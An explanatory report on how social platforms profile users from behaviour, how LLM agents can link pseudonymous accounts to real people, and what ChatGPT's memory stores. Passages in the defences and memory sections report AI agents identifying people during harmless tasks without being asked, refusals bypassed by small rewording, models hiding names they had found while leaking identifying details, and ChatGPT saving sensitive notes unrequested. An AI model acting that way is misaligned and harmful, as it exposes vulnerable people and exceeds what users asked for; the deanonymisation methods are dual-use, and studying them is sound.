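Nadia is three times as likely to like the sunrise as the complaint, and four times as likely to block the person who posted the complaint as the person who posted the sunrise. The complaint still comes first because she may well reply to argue with it. If a reply counted for only twice as much as a like, the sunrise would score 0.12 and the complaint 0.06, so the sunrise would come first. The order changes when a reply is worth 3.5 likes. Nadia's likely behaviour is the same in both cases, so the order depends on how much the company values each kind of reaction.

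Before showing the posts, the software lowers the scores of those by authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of those from accounts the user doesn't follow. A final check removes deleted posts, spam and violent material.

X says it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" from this system. A hand-engineered feature is a quantity that a programmer defines in advance, such as the number of travel posts someone liked last month. The new model instead uses the sequence of Nadia's actions, such as liking one post, replying to another and watching a video to the end. Her profile therefore doesn't need a statement such as "Nadia likes travel", or an entry for her income or religion.

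The sequence can still have the same effect as such an entry. If people with histories like Nadia's tend to linger on posts about fertility treatment, the model can show her those posts even though nobody has recorded that the subject might concern her. That makes the profile hard to challenge, since it contains no statement that she could call false. This is still profiling under the GDPR, because the definition covers predicting someone's interests or behaviour and doesn't require a readable description.

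### What X's code leaves out

The most important omission is the weights. Without them, nobody outside X can tell whether its feed would put the sunrise or the complaint first. The weights can be very uneven. According to a widely read analysis of the code X released in 2023, one reply was worth 27 likes, or 150 if the original poster engaged with it.

The January release also lacked the training data, a trained model and the advertising code that X's owner, Elon Musk, had promised, as the trade publication PPC Land (2026) noted. The May update added a miniature trained model and code for placing advertisements. Outsiders can now run the whole process on their own computers, but not with the model that ranks X's actual feed.

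Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, argues in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the new code is less transparent than it might appear. In earlier versions, programmers wrote certain preferences into the code, where anyone could read them. In the new system, the model would have learned any such preferences. Wiedemann believes that it has learned to favour right-wing populists, whose posts provoke many reactions. The published code can't show whether he is right. Angry posts may attract replies, which raise a score, but also blocks and reports, which lower it, and the code omits the weights that determine the balance.

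*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) is the fullest independent examination, though it covers an older system. Using the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X had released by 2025, it works backwards from the finished timeline, tracing each decision to the data and models behind it. At 13 points, decisions could not be traced further because the running code needed something missing from the release. For example, the released code included 30 ranking weights, but each had a default value of zero, so with the published values alone the weighted sum would give every post the same score.

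Bekavac and Mayer also found that Grok, X's language model, labelled the political inclination of each post, with values including left, right and neutral. The label was only for metrics, according to a comment in the code, and none of the published ranking code used it. However, the code could log how many left-wing, right-wing and neutral posts each viewer had received, together with the viewer's user ID. Logging was off by default, and outsiders can't tell whether X ever turned it on. Such a log would be a readable record of someone's political reading and would come close to special-category data, even though X could rank posts without it.

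### Studying TikTok from outside

*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) analysed data that 347 TikTok users had requested from the company under the GDPR and donated to researchers. Each file listed, in order, what the person had watched, liked, searched for and followed. The study used the first 1,000 recommendations to each of the 220 people who had received at least that many.

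The researchers wanted to separate "exploit" videos, which TikTok showed people because of their earlier behaviour, from "explore" videos, which tested whether they might like something else. TikTok's data doesn't give the reason for each recommendation, so they inferred it with seven rules. For example, a video counted as "exploit" if it shared a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked or watched to the end, or if its creator appeared among those 50.

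Some videos will satisfy such rules by chance. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, which removes any real personalisation, about 20% still counted as exploit, compared with a little over half in the real feeds. Allowing for these chance matches, Vombatkere and colleagues concluded that TikTok had personalised between 30% and 50% of the videos. The range is rough because TikTok may personalise a video for reasons that no hashtag reveals. But it suggests that a new user's feed contains a lot of experimentation, which gives a platform some chance of discovering Nadia's interest in chess.

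Vombatkere and colleagues compared the TikTok users with the most and least personalised feeds. Those with the most personalised feeds had liked 14% of the videos they were shown, against 3% in the other group, and 30% of the videos came from creators they followed, against 2%. The difference in watching was smaller, at 93% of a video's length on average compared with 84%. The researchers concluded that liking and following were the main drivers of personalisation. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because their rules counted a video as personalised if it resembled one that the user had liked. Someone who likes many videos would therefore have more of their feed counted as personalised even if TikTok ignored likes.

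Experiments with automated accounts, or bots, avoid this problem because researchers can vary one behaviour at a time. In a 2022 experiment, Boeker and Urman also found that following creators influenced the feed most. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to reproduce these results in early 2025. They ran bots in pairs on TikTok's website. In each pair, one bot watched some videos for longer, liked them or followed their creators, while the other did not.

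This time, watching had the strongest effect and following came second. Liking videos on consistent topics took longer to work. The share of videos on those topics fell at first, then rose steeply after about 1,000 videos. Watching a video twice had little more effect than watching it once, but watching it four times had a strong effect.

If watching does outweigh liking and following, people have less control over their feeds than they may think. In Goffman's terms, a like is an expression that someone gives, while the time they spend on a video is mostly one that they give off. A person who follows only news and science accounts but can't stop watching videos of fights may get a feed full of fights.

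However, the evidence for this ranking is weak. Watching reduced the similarity between paired feeds by only 2.1% when the bots chose videos at random, and by 1.4% when they chose them by topic. A different measure of similarity could change the conclusion. Mosnar and colleagues also requested the bots' own data from TikTok and found that most accounts had no record of their likes and follows. Ordinary accounts that used only the website had the same gap. TikTok's recommender may never have received those signals, in which case the study did not fairly compare them with watching.

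Reproducing the earlier work took several people five months, or about nine person-months in total. One team's code was incomplete and another's was no longer available. Some earlier bots had watched the videos they were supposed to be interested in for less time than other videos. TikTok had also changed. It banned some of the bots, and two bots that behaved identically now received feeds with a similarity of only 10%, compared with 35% in the 2022 study. The earlier findings may have been correct at the time, but they may no longer describe the feed.

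### Behaving for the algorithm

Bots behave as researchers program them to, but people may behave differently because they know that software is recording them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they had built themselves. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The player chose every song at random, so nothing the participants did affected what came next. Only the instructions varied, in two ways:

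- **Incentive:** The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population.
- **Information:** Before the second session, some participants learned that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. Others learned that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and the rest received no such information.

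Participants who believed that likes and dislikes mattered most liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who believed that listening time mattered most. Those who were given no information fell about halfway between. People who expected recommendations seem to have used the session to teach the algorithm rather than to enjoy the music. They gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than people who didn't expect recommendations, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds.

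One objection is that participants were doing what they thought the researchers wanted. People told that likes matter, for example, may press Like to be helpful. Cen and colleagues reply that some of the changes were in behaviour the instructions hadn't mentioned. Participants told about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes than those told nothing, and people who expected recommendations clicked more on other controls, such as pause.

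Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that the two kinds of instruction reinforced each other, which they call surprising. If people adapt in order to get better recommendations, information about the algorithm should matter most to those who expect recommendations. They suggest that people already believe likes are the best way to influence recommendations, so those with a reason to influence them press Like more often whatever they are told about the algorithm. Another possibility is that the promise of recommendations made the task more interesting. The experiment clearly shows that people's beliefs about an algorithm change their behaviour, but the reason is less clear.

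Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% clearly described adapting their behaviour outside the lab to influence what they would see later. Another 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and its results varied considerably (standard deviation: 19 percentage points). The question was also leading, and the participants weren't a representative sample. The 47% is therefore a rough indication that the habit is common.

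One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk recommendations. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that similar ones wouldn't fill their feeds. Some looked up embarrassing subjects in a private browser window, kept several YouTube accounts, or worried about letting a friend with different tastes search for music on their phone. One tried to be "purposefully unpredictable" on YouTube by disliking good videos and leaving the room while bad ones played.

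These habits undermine an assumption on which most recommenders rely. Economists call it revealed preference when they infer what people want from what they choose. In a recommender, the usual version is that someone's reaction to a video depends on the video and not on the software that selected it. Cen and colleagues express the difference with a function U(Z, B), the enjoyment a person gets from reacting to item Z with behaviour B. A naive user chooses the behaviour that makes U as large as possible now. A strategic user tries to maximise the expected total over all the items to come:

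U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

These can lead to opposite choices, because what the user does with the first item may affect which items follow. Suppose Nadia comes across a cat video she would enjoy, and plans to see nine more videos before bed. Watching it is worth 1 point to her and skipping it is worth 0. She believes that if she watches it, the next nine will all be about cats, at 0.3 points each, and if she skips it, they will be a mixture worth 0.6 points each. Watching gives her 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 points and skipping gives her 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, so she skips a video she would have liked, and the platform records that she isn't interested in cats.

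What people do on a platform depends partly on what they think it records. Suppose a user likes cat videos but doesn't want her feed filled with them. If she thinks the platform tracks what she watches, she may skip a cat video. If she thinks it records only likes, she may watch the video without pressing Like. The platform then collects different data about her even though her taste in cats hasn't changed. This also makes it harder for companies to test a new recommender, because people who press Like more often may be enjoying its suggestions or trying to correct them.

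Behaviour can still be useful evidence when people adapt it for the software. Many of them do so to help the software profile them accurately, and a deliberate like can reveal more about someone's wishes than a careless one. But the platform logs that like as observed data, although the person meant it as a message, and may misinterpret it by treating it as a spontaneous reaction. Job applicants may similarly adjust their behaviour when they know that software is assessing them.

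### Instagram's profile in words

Instagram ranks posts in much the same way as X. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* (2026) describes one retrieval stage and two ranking stages, which use people's engagement history to select photos and videos. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, the last step in the main feed scores and orders about 500 posts.

Since December 2025, Instagram has also offered "Your Algorithm", a feature that shows users an AI-written summary of the inferred interests that influence their recommendations. Users can ask for more or less of a topic or add a new one. The feature began with short videos, called Reels, in the United States and by June 2026 covered all of Instagram worldwide, in English, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). Some recommended posts now carry labels such as "From Running" to show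 which interest led to them.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta, Instagram's owner, produces the list. A language model proposes interests, such as "street style", based on a selection of the user's recent activity. Other software then searches the person's history for evidence of each interest and discards any with fewer than three supporting events. It also removes duplicates, which it identifies by whether the same activity supports both interests, even if they are worded differently. Two interests can therefore be duplicates for one person but not for another.

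When 393 users reviewed 7,261 of the interests on their lists, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. That is much more impressive than the personality predictions, but the task is easier because the software lists topics someone has been watching and can leave out uncertain ones. Requiring three supporting events makes the list more accurate but shorter. In a separate test, the deployed software connected only 54.4% of the items in people's histories to any interest on their lists. The rest of their behaviour can still affect their feeds through the embeddings, which users can't read. Guo and colleagues state that the list doesn't show everything the recommender has learned.

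The mistakes show another weakness in treating behaviour as preference, since the software often made wrong inferences from accurate records of what people did. When users rejected an interest, the most common reason, at 41%, was that they had viewed the content without being personally interested in it. Someone might watch wedding videos because a friend keeps sending them, for example. In another 29% of cases, the interest had been temporary.

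Users can also share the list with friends and followers in their Stories, which blurs Goffman's distinction between expressions given and given off. The interests came from behaviour that people mostly didn't intend as a statement about themselves, but sharing the list turns them into one. A "Your Algorithm" list may even be more convincing than a profile bio, because it appears to come from a neutral observer. However, it may not be neutral, since users can edit it before sharing it.

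Editing a shared list also changes both what followers see about the user and what Instagram recommends. Suppose Nadia plans to share her list and deletes "reality TV" because her colleagues follow her. She still wants to watch reality TV, but Instagram will show her less of it. If she adds "contemporary painting" to impress the same people, Instagram will show her paintings. This is a new form of context collapse, with the recommender as one of the audiences. It is unknown how many people edit their lists for show. Labels of this kind may also affect how people see themselves.

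### Do the controls work?

Meta's own measurements suggest that declaring an interest on Instagram changes what people see. The average user was shown a matching video for 79.6% of their new interests on the day they declared them. Instagram would have shown some of these videos anyway, but in a randomised test using a slightly narrower measure, turning off the software that responds to declared interests reduced the share by 33.5 percentage points. The software searches for matching videos, raises their scores and reserves a few of the top places for them. It also counts how often each topic has recently appeared, to prevent one new interest from flooding the feed.

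Removing an interest is less complete. In another randomised test, Guo and colleagues extended the existing filter to also demote posts similar to topics users had rejected. These topics then reappeared 11.8% less often, so they had been getting past the filter, and many still did.

People also reacted inconsistently to what they had asked for. They liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched a declared interest and 9.90% of the others, yet they spent 10% less time on the matching posts and were slightly more likely to skip them within three seconds. Perhaps people ask for topics they would like to care about and then get bored. They may also press Like to tell Instagram that it has understood them, as some of Cen and colleagues' participants would. Or the matching videos may be less entertaining. This comparison wasn't randomised, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.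 Whatever the reason, a company would reach different conclusions about the feature depending on whether it measured likes or viewing time.

Meta employees wrote *CLEAR*. The best independent evidence on such controls concerns TikTok. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used automated accounts in TikTok's mobile app, which avoids the problem of likes and follows going missing on the website. They trained accounts to show an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts so they could compare what happened when accounts with the same history behaved differently.

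Some copies skipped all of the next 200 videos. Others watched any videos on the chosen topic and then pressed the "Not Interested" button. Both methods reduced the amount of that topic in the feed, and the button usually worked better than skipping, even though the accounts that used it had watched the videos first. But TikTok hides the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video, where many people may never find it.

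In the last phase, some accounts stopped signalling disinterest and started watching the topic again. Many of their feeds soon filled with it, more often for cooking and fitness than for betting. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. Responding to what an account now watches may be right when someone's interest in cooking returns, but if a person is trying to stop gambling, a request to see no more betting videos ought to hold even if they watch some in a moment of weakness. Instagram's system is designed to keep such requests until the user changes them, whatever they watch in the meantime, but its incomplete filter limits how well this works.

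People can also avoid much of this prediction. Bekavac and Mayer note that the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling. Meta's *User Control* (2026) lists a feed that shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. People who choose this feed give up recommended posts from strangers.

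## Linking pseudonymous accounts to real people

People can avoid context collapse by keeping separate accounts for separate audiences, often under different names. A pseudonym is a lasting name that doesn't reveal who is using it. It lets someone build a reputation and return to old conversations, which is difficult without a name. Suppose Nadia, whose aunt mentioned her treatment under a holiday photograph, also posts on a patients' forum as "tomatoweather". She can ask about side effects there without her employer or her aunt finding out. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues count activists, abuse survivors and whistleblowers among those who depend on anonymity (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026).

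Pseudonyms have never offered much protection against a determined investigator. After a few hundred posts, Nadia has probably mentioned her town, her job and her ten days in Seville, and someone patient could compare these details with what is public under her real name. But few people have a reason to spend days doing that. Researchers call this protection practical obscurity, meaning that anyone could in principle find or connect the information, but doing so takes too much effort to be worthwhile. The protection disappears if the work becomes easy.

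### From film ratings to forum posts

A few ordinary details are often enough to single someone out. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated in 2000 that about 87% of Americans had a unique combination of ZIP code, date of birth and gender. Using such details to connect a record to a named person is called re-identification.

People's tastes can identify them as well as their birth dates can. In 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It had removed the names and assured customers that nothing in the data could identify them. Narayanan and Shmatikov's *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (2008) showed that someone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings, with dates accurate to within two weeks, could pick out that subscriber's record in 99% of cases, even if two of the ratings were wrong.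 In 68% of cases, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough.

Identifying someone takes little information. Picking one person out of 480,189 takes about 19 yes-or-no answers if each answer halves the number of people left. Knowing that someone has rated a film that only one subscriber in 1,000 has rated gives about as much information as ten of those answers. If rating one such film is unrelated to rating another, knowing that someone has rated both leaves fewer than one other person on average. Most people have watched a few obscure films, so most records are unique.

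Narayanan and Shmatikov then compared the Netflix data with the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film website IMDb, and found two very strong matches. They kept the sample small to respect IMDb's terms of use and had no way to confirm the matches, so the result can't be used to estimate how many people were at risk. They also pointed out that such a link can't be undone. If an exposed subscriber opens a new account under another name and discusses the same films, the old record can expose the new account too.

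This method required data in tables. Forum posts are free text, so a person had to read them until LLMs could do it instead. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) studied attribute inference, which means working out facts about a writer that the text may not state. In one of their examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 concludes that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers often make that manoeuvre.

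The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and labelled what they could infer about each writer's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess matched their labels 85% of the time, and it cost about a hundredth as much as human labelling and took far less time. It did better on location (86%) than on income (63%).

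However, the labels were the researchers' own inferences, and no Reddit user confirmed them. Covering eight attributes for 520 people would take 4,160 labels, and the researchers were confident enough to use only 1,066. GPT-4 therefore came close to a careful human reader on the questions such a reader could answer, which were about a quarter of the total. This still matters for practical obscurity, because no person would read millions of accounts that carefully.

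### Matching accounts with LLMs

Lermen and colleagues used LLMs to identify people rather than only infer their attributes. The LLMs pick out identifying details in what people write, search for accounts with similar details, and check the most promising matches.

Testing such a method is awkward. Trying it on people who are really hiding would expose them, and nobody could check the answers. The researchers therefore built three test datasets in which they already knew the ground truth, meaning the correct matches:

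- **Hacker News and LinkedIn:** Some users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, link to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts and tested whether software could match them up again.
- **Reddit, split by time:** They cut each user's comments into an earlier and a later half, at least a year apart, and treated the halves as two accounts.
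- **Reddit, split by community:** They separated what people had written in Reddit's main film forum from what they had written in smaller ones, and kept only their opinions of films.

The table gives the share of accounts that the method matched correctly when 90% of its answers were right.

| Test | Accounts to match | Candidates | Matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News and LinkedIn | 987 | about 89,000 | about 55% |
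| Reddit, split by time | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67% |
| Reddit, split by community | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% |

The paper's method matched up to 68% of accounts, compared with close to 0% for the best method without LLMs, an adaptation of the Netflix technique. On the Hacker News test, it matched 68% of accounts with 1,000 candidates, and the rate fell by only 13 percentage points with 89,000.

The researchers also tried an AI agent with web access on people who had not identified themselves. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify the 33 who had discussed their past research, and gave names for 11 of them. The researchers checked the names by hand and judged nine to be right. The other two didn't fit the transcripts. No interviewee confirmed any of the matches. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*,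 later examined the whole collection of 1,250 interviews, which also covers other occupations, and verified 43 matches (3.4%), again without confirmation from the interviewees.

These percentages are small, but the attempts cost little. In a related test on Hacker News users, Lermen and colleagues' agent cost between $1 and $4 per person. Antipov (2026) describes another experiment in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*. Researchers from ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and the evaluation group METR hired three private detectives to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers' families, relationships and homes, and compared their results with an AI agent's. The detectives got 55% right at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent did as well for $16, and got 78% right for $70. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the detectives, who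 could not interview witnesses or visit places as they normally would. Even so, very few people have ever been investigated by a detective, and many more might be if an investigation costs $16.

### The people it names wrongly

Two measures describe how well such a system works. It can name someone or decline to guess, and so it can fail either by giving a wrong name or by giving none:

precision = correct names ÷ all names given

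recall = correct names ÷ all accounts that have a true match

If 10,000 pseudonymous accounts all have a true match among the candidates, a system with 68% recall identifies 6,800 of them correctly. At 90% precision, it also gives wrong names for about 760 accounts, and it declines to guess for the other 2,440 or so. The operator can't tell from the resulting list of about 7,560 names which ones are wrong.

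People using such a system can reduce wrong matches by accepting only its most confident answers. In the test that split Reddit accounts by time, raising precision from 90% to 99% reduced recall from 67% to 38%. At 99% precision, a search of 10,000 accounts would produce 3,840 correct names and about 39 wrong ones. Whoever is searching decides how much confidence to require, and they may not care much about avoiding wrong names. For example, a man looking for the ex-partner who has written about his violence may turn up at a stranger's home.

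People wrongly named as the author of a post may find it hard to prove that they didn't write it, since there is no equivalent of logging in to the account to show that they did. The errors are also likely to be believable, because a system that looks for similar details will tend to confuse Nadia with another woman of her age who does the same job in the same town. That woman's colleagues may well find the match convincing.

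A system can also find the right person and still get facts about them wrong. In the study that Antipov describes, the agent compiled dossiers averaging 12,800 words on about 140 consenting volunteers. Of the 89 who reviewed theirs in full, almost 97% found at least one error. A closer check of 20 volunteers' dossiers found that about 3% of the statements were false, which would mean nine false statements in a dossier of 300. In one case the agent mistook a pet cat's Facebook page for that of a volunteer's sister. In another it wrongly cast doubt on a volunteer's professional achievements, an error that could lose someone a job, particularly when the rest of the dossier is accurate.

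### Do the results apply to careful users?

The test datasets probably make recall look too high. People who link their forum account to LinkedIn aren't hiding, and may have written more freely than people who are. The two halves of a split account come from one person on one website, but someone with a secret account may avoid the subjects they discuss elsewhere. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

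In these tests, success depended heavily on what people had revealed. The agent with web access found 67% of a group of Hacker News users, but only 9 of 36 people who had discussed software careers on Reddit, many of whom had mentioned no employer or project that would set them apart. In the film test, the method matched 3% of people who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. People who stick to one subject and say little about themselves are much harder to find, at least by this method.

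Lermen and colleagues argue that precision should carry over to ordinary accounts better than recall, since a system that can decline uncertain matches should not make more wrong guesses about them. But precision also depends on the share of accounts that have a match. Many people on a forum have no public profile under their own name, and any name the system gives for them is wrong. The researchers estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could find 9% of those matches at 90% precision.

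The test was too small to support that estimate. Among a million accounts, 100 would have a match, and the method would find nine of them. For 90% precision, it could then name the wrong person for only one of the other 999,900 accounts. The test included only 5,000 accounts without a match, so it can't establish an error rate that low. If the true rate were one wrong name per 10,000 such accounts, the test would probably have found no errors, but a search of a million accounts would produce about 100 wrong names alongside the nine right ones. The method's precision in a search of a whole platform is therefore unknown.

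Newer models can also identify a writer without a web search or a list of candidates. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews of machine learning papers from 2020, which had never been public. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. A username isn't a real name, but the result suggests that a person who opens a second account to ask one embarrassing question could be traced to their main one.

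The models had presumably been trained on a lot of these people's writing. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92% of stories by people it described as very familiar, and of none of the 91 stories by unfamiliar writers. This puts a prolific blogger or academic at much greater risk than someone like Nadia, who has published little under her own name. Her risk comes mainly from what she says about herself, so not mentioning her town and job would help her more than it would help the academic.

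### Showing people what software infers

*The Neighborhood* (Yu, Símon and Wilson, International Conference on Web and Social Media, 2026) tested whether seeing an AI-written profile of themselves would make people more cautious. The researchers built a mock social network with AI-generated users and posts, and told 262 participants that they were trying out a new platform. Participants created a profile and spent at least five minutes posting, commenting, liking and following.

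The researchers then told participants that an LLM could infer personal traits from this activity and offered each of them a report on themselves, which 218 accepted. GPT-4o's inferences matched the details participants had given the recruitment company 78% of the time for gender and 43% of the time for age.

The result for gender is well above the 52% that a program would have achieved by answering "male" every time. The result for age is less impressive. In a preliminary test, the researchers had sorted people into five age groups, including 27 to 45. If the reports used the same groups, choosing 27 to 45 for everybody would probably have beaten the model, since 58% of participants were aged 25 to 44. Some participants had also typed their region into their profiles, so the model could read it there.

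Most participants had described themselves as very protective of their data. Those who received accurate reports were surprised or impressed, and a few were "freaked out". Several whose age the model had underestimated were pleased. Some said they had entered false details from the start. Afterwards, 56.7% of participants said they expected to think more carefully about what they did online and what it might reveal.

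People who expect to be careful may not be. The researchers asked the question minutes after the reveal, when the answer they hoped for was fairly obvious, and didn't check later whether anyone had changed their behaviour. Yu and colleagues suggest a follow-up study to find out. It's also unclear from the answers what people would change. Someone who thinks more carefully might remove their home town from a profile, which is a small loss, or might stop writing about an illness altogether, which is a larger one.

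### Defences and what they cost

Platforms can limit how much data anyone may collect, detect automated copying and restrict bulk downloads. Lermen, in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, considers these the most effective measures in the short term. They make it harder to search a whole forum, but a stalker interested in one account can still read it page by page, and they don't affect copies that people have already made. They hardly restrict what users can write, but they are more of a burden on independent researchers, including those who study recommender systems with automated accounts.

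AI companies can train models to refuse requests to identify pseudonymous users, and can monitor how people use the models. Lermen's agents sometimes refused, but small changes to the request got around the refusals, and Desai and colleagues found that models rarely refused to name an author. Misuse is hard to detect because it involves summarising and comparing texts, which are among the most common uses of LLMs. Companies also can't monitor models that people run on their own computers. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that agents sometimes linked data to individuals during harmless tasks without being asked, so there was no request for the model to refuse.

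A model that withholds a name may still have found it. Wen and Li tested this on 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had publicly identified themselves. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced correct identifications from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already found it in its searches, and 58% still described details that set the person apart, which might be enough for a colleague to recognise them. Strict refusals would not hurt pseudonymous writers, though they would also stop Nadia from using a model to check how easily someone could identify her.

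Nadia could protect herself by sharing fewer specifics. Lermen suggests that people ask themselves whether a team of clever investigators could identify them from their posts, because if so, an LLM probably could too. Nadia can easily leave out Seville. But a question about side effects is of little use without the drug, the dose and her approximate age, and these details also help identify her. Other patients also answer her partly because they have come to know her.

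People who start again under a new name every so often would limit how much each account reveals, but they would lose the reputation and friendships attached to the old one. The accounts may still be linked. The test that split Reddit accounts by time imitates someone who abandons an account and opens another at least a year later, and the method reconnected two-thirds of them. Deleting old posts keeps them from new readers but, as Desai and colleagues note, doesn't remove them from models already trained on them.

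Nadia could also post false details. When Wen and Li replaced identifying facts with plausible false ones, the models' average accuracy halved, although several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. On a forum where people compare treatments, though, false details would mislead the people she came to talk to.

Finally, software can rewrite the text to hide identifying details, but blanking out names and places isn't enough. In Staab and colleagues' study, GPT-4 still inferred location with 55% accuracy after this was done, down from 86%, because slang and local habits remained. When Wen and Li masked names in a sample of interviews that models had identified, at least one model still identified 85% of them.

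Having an LLM rephrase everything goes further, but Desai and colleagues found that it only partly helped. It can also change what the writer said. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), human judges found no false information in 87% of passages rewritten by the study's own method, compared with 50% when an LLM was given a minimal instruction, which is probably closer to what most people would try. Nadia would have to check every rewritten post for errors about her treatment, and the forum's regulars would no longer recognise her writing style.

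## What ChatGPT remembers about its users

Nadia could ask ChatGPT, OpenAI's AI assistant, about side effects instead of asking other patients. Strangers on a forum and her relatives wouldn't see her question, but ChatGPT might keep a note of what she said about her health and use it months later, when she asks about something else. OpenAI calls this feature memory, and Google and Anthropic have added similar features to their assistants.

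### From a message to a memory

A large language model doesn't retain anything between conversations by itself. It writes each answer from the text that the surrounding software gives it, so whatever it seems to remember about a user must be in that text. ChatGPT adds this information in two ways.

The older one is a list of short notes, which OpenAI calls saved memories. It works in three steps:

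1. While answering a message, the model judges whether the message contains something that could be useful in later conversations. "Remember that I'm vegetarian" is an obvious case, but the user doesn't have to ask.
2. The model writes a short note and passes it to a tool called "bio", which saves it to the user's account, separately from the conversation.
3. In later conversations, the software adds the saved notes to the text that the model works from.

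Suppose Nadia asks for dinner recipes and mentions that her treatment makes her nauseous. ChatGPT might save "User is having medical treatment and often feels nauseous". A month later she asks for help planning a work trip, and ChatGPT suggests leaving time to rest between meetings because of her treatment. She may be grateful for the suggestion, but it could also reveal her treatment to a colleague if she is showing them the plan. People who open a new chat for each subject might expect the subjects to stay separate, but memory connects them. This resembles context collapse, except that it merges occasions instead of audiences.

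The second way draws on the conversations themselves. According to an update to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), ChatGPT began to refer to all of a user's past conversations in April 2025, at first for paying users. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that saved notes stay until the user deletes them, but the details ChatGPT takes from past chats can change as it updates what is useful.

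OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the process behind this, which runs in the background and combines information from many conversations. In June 2026 the company released a much more capable version that also updates memories as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that paying users in the United States would get it first and free users in the following weeks.

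ChatGPT's memory can now draw on more than what someone has typed into it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved notes, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, depending on the user's plan and region. Someone who connects Gmail also gives ChatGPT access to what friends and colleagues have written to them. The newer version shows a summary that users can correct instead of the list of notes. Like Instagram's list of interests, the summary leaves out some of what the software can use. Some users can switch back to the older list, which is easier to check because it shows each note separately.

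Deleting a memory can take several steps. If Nadia deletes the chat about recipes, the note about her treatment stays. If she deletes only the note, ChatGPT may pick up the same information from the chat. She has to delete both, along with any file or connected email that mentions the treatment. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted note for up to 30 days. The "Don't mention this again" option only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up.

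### Who decides what to save

The most detailed evidence on what ChatGPT saves concerns the older list of saved notes. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 80 regular users, mostly from the United States and Europe, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. The users obtained copies of their data from OpenAI under the GDPR and donated them to the researchers. Fifteen users had no saved notes. The other 65 had 2,050 in total, which came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 messages. In those conversations, about one message in eleven led to a note.

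Of the notes, 84 (4%) followed an explicit request, and ChatGPT saved the other 96% without being asked. To detect requests, the researchers searched the preceding message for terms such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". This method would miss "from now on, call me Nadia" and might count a question about how to save money. The terms Dash and colleagues list are all English, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But even if the search found only one request in five, about 80% of the notes would still have been unrequested.

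In a larger analysis, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined 12,112 notes from 766 people, including users in India, Brazil and Pakistan, and found signs of a request in an even smaller share, 0.6%. GPT-5 labelled the notes without a full human check, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but both analyses found that requests are rare.

Users may welcome some of the notes ChatGPT saves without being asked. Someone who tells it that they're vegetarian probably hopes not to have to repeat it. Others may mention a fact only because the current question requires it, and not expect ChatGPT to keep it. The 96% figure includes both kinds of note and doesn't separate them.

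### Sensitive notes and OpenAI's promise

When OpenAI announced memory in February 2024, it said it was taking steps to steer ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details", unless the user explicitly asked it to. Its help pages still contained a similar promise in January 2026.

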